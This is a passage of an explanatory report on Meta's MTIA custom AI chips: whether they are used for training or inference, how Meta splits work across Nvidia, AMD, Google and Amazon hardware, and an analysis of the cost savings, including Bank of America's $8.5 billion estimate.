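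The format shows that Meta's designers had training in mind, but not necessarily for Meta's largest models. It could equally help train recommendation models, which the MTIA 400 also supports, or adapt a finished language model to a new task. ServeTheHome itself describes the MTIA 400 as a return to inference after the MTIA 300. Meta has not published a training result for the chip.

### A possible part in training

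According to The Information, Meta is moving away from trying to train its largest models entirely on its own chips, because Nvidia's lead has grown. Meta could still use its own chips for part of that training, since a company can divide the work between different kinds of chip.

After pre-training, developers commonly improve a language model through reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Generating the answers is ordinary inference and can take up much of the time. An MTIA 450 could in principle run that inference while GPUs calculated the gradients and updated the model.

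Meta would then have to copy the updated parameters to the MTIA chips regularly and make sure both kinds of chip gave nearly the same probabilities for each token, because the method can become unstable if the probabilities differ too much. Meta has not announced any such arrangement, but it would be an easier first step than pre-training a large model on MTIA alone.

### What Meta has said since March

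Meta's statements since the roadmap have been about inference, recommendation and cost. Yee Jiun Song said in March that inference demand was "what we're currently focused on", according to LexisNexis. In April, Meta (2026) announced an agreement with Broadcom covering several generations of chips and described MTIA as "optimized for inference and recommendation at scale."

On the earnings call of 29 April, Zuckerberg said that Meta was rolling out more than one gigawatt of the custom chips it was developing with Broadcom, alongside systems from AMD and Nvidia. The transcript (Meta, 2026) contains nothing about training models on those chips. Li said that Meta's infrastructure spending would support the training of future models and, "most importantly", provide enough inference capacity for personal and business agents. She was talking about all of Meta's computing capacity, so her remark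 does not show whether MTIA will be used for either purpose.

In her prepared remarks in July, Li discussed custom silicon but did not repeat the hope of training models on it. Zuckerberg expected a significant portion of Meta's computing power to go to training. Later in the call, analyst Doug Anmuth asked why Meta was buying computing capacity while considering selling some of its own, and suggested that different chips might suit training and inference. Zuckerberg replied mainly that demand far exceeded supply, and that Meta could earn more by building AI products than by selling all of its capacity.

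Coverage of the October call, such as Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), focused on the Muse agent and Zuckerberg's efficiency target for it. Meta could pursue that target without changing how it trains its models.

Song discussed the MTIA 450 and 500 in interviews in September. Engineers tested the first MTIA 450 samples by running language models that were already trained, so those tests do not show that the chip can train one.

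Meta trained its released Muse models on Nvidia GPUs. The MTIA 300 is still the only MTIA chip Meta has confirmed using for training, and the company uses it to train models that select posts and ads.

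## Which work stays on chips that Meta buys or rents?

Meta trains its large generative models on Nvidia GPUs and runs its Muse models and agents on Nvidia hardware. It has agreed to deploy up to six gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and it now runs some of its models in production on Google's AI chips. Under its April 2026 agreement with Broadcom, Meta made a first commitment of a little over one gigawatt of MTIA chips, about 7% of the 14 gigawatts of computing capacity it is aiming for by 2027. Bank of America estimates that MTIA could save Meta $8.5 billion in 2027, but the published assumptions give that figure only if MTIA supplies about one gigawatt that year.

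### Nvidia GPUs and the Prometheus cluster

Meta signed new deals with Nvidia, AMD and Google within about a month of one another, around the time it reportedly cancelled its Olympus training chip. The Nvidia deal, announced in February 2026, covers millions of chips, according to Fortune (2026).

Many of Meta's Nvidia GPUs are in Prometheus, its cluster in Ohio. In October, Lee and colleagues wrote that it had hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings. The cluster used two Nvidia platforms. One of them, which Meta calls Catalina, connects 72 GPUs across two racks so that they work as a single accelerator. A third platform, based on the new Vera Rubin generation, was due soon.

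Meta completed the first phase of Prometheus and used it to train the Muse models, including Muse Wonder. Useful work took up more than 85% of the time in Muse Wonder's pre-training runs and more than 90% in its reinforcement learning runs. Interruptions came about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, so a job on 50,000 GPUs would stop roughly every 56 minutes. Meta has since raised the interval to 54,000 GPU-hours. A new training chip would need similar reliability.

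Meta plans to expand Prometheus to about a million GPUs. In February, Meta (2026) expected the finished cluster to provide one gigawatt, which seems too little for that many. *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) lists Meta's disclosed figure of 150 megawatts for 83,000 GPUs of the kind Catalina uses. At that rate, about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, a million would need 1.8 gigawatts. Either the plan has grown since February or Meta counts power or GPUs differently in the two posts.

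Meta also runs its finished Muse models and agents on Nvidia infrastructure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia, Meta Deepen AI Ties With $3 Billion Investment Deal* (2026). Other chips could handle part of the traffic, but Meta's most important generative product depends on Nvidia for now. On 26 October, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the two companies would work together to improve training and inference for Muse. Meta also intends to buy more Vera Rubin systems.

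### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD (2026) announced on 24 February that it had agreed to supply Meta with up to six gigawatts of GPUs over several years and several chip generations. It planned to start shipping custom GPUs based on its MI450 design for the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026. Tech Brew (2026) valued the deal at $60 billion and Fortune at up to $100 billion, or between $10 billion and $17 billion per gigawatt.

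Mark Zuckerberg said the deal would provide "efficient inference compute", and at least some of that inference may be recommendation. *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4* (Shilov, 2026) describes a July report of an MI400 version for Meta that has a third of the usual memory and is optimised for recommendation systems. A typical ranking model at Meta, at 100 to 300 gigabytes, would fit on one to three of these chips. The smaller memory would make the chip much cheaper but less versatile, the same compromise Meta made with the MTIA 200. If the report is right, AMD will compete with MTIA for recommendation work, which Meta's own chips have done longest.

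Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are custom AI chips, like MTIA, but Google also supplies them to other companies. In October, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* that TPUs were serving AI models in production at Meta. The TPUs run these models through SGLang, a program for running language models, similar to vLLM. SGLang previously needed Google's JAX framework to use TPUs, but a new version works directly with PyTorch, so engineers can move most models to TPUs without rewriting them.

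Meta also uses Amazon's Graviton CPUs, which Amazon rents out through its cloud. An AI agent that books a restaurant must open web pages, run small programs and keep track of several tasks, and a CPU suits much of this work better than an AI accelerator. Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, said Graviton would "run the CPU-intensive workloads behind agentic AI", according to Futurum Group's *Meta's AWS Pact Reframes the Graviton CPU as an AI Workhorse*.

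### How much of Meta's capacity is MTIA?

SiliconANGLE's *Meta doubles down on partnership with Broadcom on custom AI processors* (2026) explains that companies measure large chip orders by the electrical power needed to run them. In April, Meta committed to more than one gigawatt of MTIA chips as the first phase of a "multi-gigawatt rollout". The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026) reports that the agreement runs until 2029 and includes chips made on a 2-nanometre process.

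The 14-gigawatt target comes from the internal memo that Reuters saw in July. Reports disagree about what it includes. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog (2026) and The News International treat it as Meta's total capacity by 2027, while AllMind AI's *The real reason Meta shares are surging* (2026) treats it as the amount Meta will add over 2026 and 2027. If the 14 gigawatts are all new capacity, MTIA's share of the total would be below 7%, because the total would also include the data centres Meta already had.

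Most of this capacity had not yet been deployed in July. According to AllMind AI, Meta had deployed one gigawatt so far in 2026 and expected to add another 5.5 in the second half of the year. The MTIA 400 was not due to go into production until September, so bought chips would have to fill nearly all of the 5.5 gigawatts.

MTIA's operating capacity is also much smaller than one might expect from the number of chips. Meta reported hundreds of thousands of them in March. Even if that meant 900,000 MTIA 200s, they would draw only about 77 megawatts at 85 watts each. If servers and networking doubled that, the total would be about what the single 83,000-GPU cluster that Lockwood describes draws. The MTIA 300s would add an unknown amount.

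| Supplier | Announced plans | Known to be in use | Known work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Millions of chips; about a million GPUs in Prometheus | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs in Prometheus, and others elsewhere | Training and running Muse; ad retrieval |
| AMD | Up to 6 GW, with the first gigawatt due to start shipping in late 2026 | Earlier MI300 and MI350 GPUs | Ad retrieval; Zuckerberg describes the new GPUs as for inference |
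| Google | A multibillion-dollar TPU deal | TPUs in production, number unknown | Inference |
| Broadcom (MTIA) | Over 1 GW at first, more by 2029 | Hundreds of thousands of inference chips, plus MTIA 300s | Recommendation training and inference |

### What decides where a model runs

Meta has not published a formula for choosing a chip. Its engineering papers and purchases point to four considerations.

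Coburn and colleagues designed the MTIA 200 for models whose most frequently used data fits in its SRAM, and left the others to GPUs. *Meta's MTIA Partnership With Broadcom Solidifies the Future of XPUs* (Burke, 2026) calls this a portfolio approach and argues that inference and recommendation suit custom chips because they are more predictable than other work. Research on new generative models is less predictable, so it benefits more from a chip that can run almost anything.

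Models with little traffic may stay on GPUs because the savings from moving them may never cover the engineering cost. Suppose five engineers spend eight months adapting a model to MTIA, and each costs Meta $500,000 a year. The work costs about $1.7 million. If running the model on MTIA costs 40% less than on GPUs, Meta must move about $4.2 million worth of the model's GPU computing to MTIA to break even, before a new model replaces it. A major ads model can easily pass that threshold, while a small experimental one may never reach it. Automatic tuning and AI-written kernels lower the threshold by reducing engineering time.

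Gaps in MTIA's software can keep a model off the chip if an operation it needs is missing. Most AI developers already write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. MBI Deep Dives' *Meta's Chip Resilience* points out that this limits how much Amazon, Google and Microsoft can use their own chips, because their cloud customers often insist on Nvidia even when an in-house chip is cheaper. Meta mostly runs its own models, so it can move them to MTIA without persuading anyone else. But Meta has considered selling spare computing capacity, and customers who rent whole machines would probably prefer GPUs. MTIA's close connection to PyTorch is also less of an advantage now that TPUs support PyTorch too.

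Meta has to run a product that launches in autumn 2026 on the chips it has at the time, even if the later MTIA 450 would run it for less. While demand for computing far exceeds supply, Meta gains from almost any chip it can install.

A shortage of electricity would change the comparison again. Burke cites a survey in which companies named physical limits such as power and cooling, rather than budget, as the main barrier to expanding AI infrastructure. The MTIA 200 only roughly matches the GPU's performance per watt, so filling a data centre with it would lower Meta's costs but not let the building handle many more requests. If power limits Meta, the newer chips will need better performance per watt.

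### When custom chips pay off

The main argument for MTIA is lower cost for the same work, and Meta reports a 44% saving for recommendation inference. Part of any saving comes from replacing a GPU maker's profit margin with Broadcom's smaller one. Suppose a GPU costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000. If a custom chip costs the same to make and Broadcom charges $18,000 for it, Meta pays 40% less and Broadcom still earns $8,000. *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has said custom chips outperform GPUs at half the cost, but Broadcom sells custom chips.

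MTIA may also help Meta negotiate with chip suppliers. If Meta spent $100 billion a year on outside chips, a 5% discount would save it $5 billion, perhaps as much as MTIA saves directly. Suppliers have offered Meta unusual terms. AMD gave Meta the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, in stages that depend partly on how many GPUs Meta buys and on AMD's share price. Nvidia agreed in October to invest $3 billion in Meta's share offering, and TechSpot's *Meta gets $3 billion from Nvidia* (2026) says Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were reportedly interested in buying up to $5 billion of the shares between them.

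MTIA's contribution to these terms is hard to judge, because a customer that can choose between Nvidia, AMD and Google has bargaining power even without a chip of its own. AMD's offer also gives Meta a financial reason to buy more AMD GPUs, which could leave less work for MTIA.

The savings on each chip have to cover the fixed costs of design, testing and software, which Meta pays before it installs any chips. If these costs came to $1 billion for one generation and each chip saved $10,000, Meta would need 100,000 chips to break even. A gigawatt could power up to about 710,000 MTIA 450s, so a company of Meta's size could recover the money in this example. The risk of not recovering it is greater if a new generation every six months leaves each design with little time in production, or if Meta cancels a design, as it reportedly did with Olympus.

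MTIA also makes Meta dependent on Broadcom for design work, packaging and networking. Tan, who still runs Broadcom, left Meta's board in April to advise Meta on chip strategy. TSMC makes the MTIA chips as well as Nvidia's and AMD's main GPUs, so a disruption at its factories would affect all three. MTIA therefore reduces Meta's dependence on GPU designers much more than its dependence on TSMC.

TechInsights' *Server Architecture Trends* (2026) describes Meta's roadmap as partly a bet that its workloads will stay stable. A similar bet failed, at least in part, when Meta's HSTU models appeared after it had finished designing the MTIA 200. Many jobs leave some of a GPU's capacity unused, but Meta can usually find another use for the GPU when its workloads change.

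Rival chips also keep improving while Meta develops its own. If the cost of a given job on GPUs fell by 30% a year, a custom chip that started out 40% cheaper would lose its entire advantage in about 17 months. A six-month delay before launch would cut its initial saving from 40% to about 28%. Meta's partnership with Nvidia could narrow the gap further, since its aims include lowering the total cost of ownership for running Muse.

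### Bank of America's $8.5 billion estimate

Duprey's article reports the Bank of America estimate in September 2026, along with the assumptions behind it:

- Meta deploys 5 to 6 gigawatts of its own capacity in 2027, at a total cost of about $200 billion.
- Chips account for 60% of that cost, or $120 billion.
- Meta's custom chips are about 40% cheaper than equivalent chips from other companies.

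Multiplying these assumptions gives $48 billion, not the $8.5 billion that Duprey reports. Meta would save $48 billion if it used MTIA for everything. To save $8.5 billion, it would have to replace about 18% of the chips with MTIA.

The missing assumption is probably the size of the MTIA deployment. Eighteen per cent of 5 to 6 gigawatts is 0.9 to 1.1 gigawatts, close to Meta's initial commitment to Broadcom. At the midpoint of 5.5 gigawatts, GPUs would cost about $21.8 billion per gigawatt, and 40% of that is $8.7 billion. The bank's estimate is therefore consistent with the saving from about one gigawatt of MTIA chips, though the article does not give that deployment size.

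The saving depends heavily on the cost of a gigawatt. The September assumptions imply $33 billion to $40 billion, but in July the same bank estimated about $22 billion, according to AllMind AI. With the July figure, one gigawatt of MTIA would save about $5.3 billion. The July estimate may have been lower because it included data centres that Meta rents, whose construction is not part of Meta's capital spending.

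The saving also depends on whether "40% cheaper" means per gigawatt or per unit of work. If MTIA costs 40% less per gigawatt but does 20% less work per watt, Meta would need 1.25 gigawatts of it to replace one gigawatt of GPUs. The chips would still cost about $5.5 billion less, but the extra quarter of a gigawatt would need about $3.6 billion of buildings, cooling and other equipment, leaving a net saving of about $1.8 billion. If MTIA did 20% more work per watt, the net saving would be about $13 billion.

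Outsiders can check the arithmetic and compare the size of the deployment with Meta's announcements, but they can't check the 40% figure because Meta has not published a price for the MTIA 450 or 500 or measured either against a GPU on a named model. The figure is close to the 44% for the MTIA 200, but that chip has cheaper memory and does different work. Duprey's account also does not mention design costs, which would reduce the saving.

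A delay of a few months to either chip could also push much of the saving into 2028. Even the full $8.5 billion would be only about 4% of the $200 billion that the bank expects Meta's new capacity to cost.
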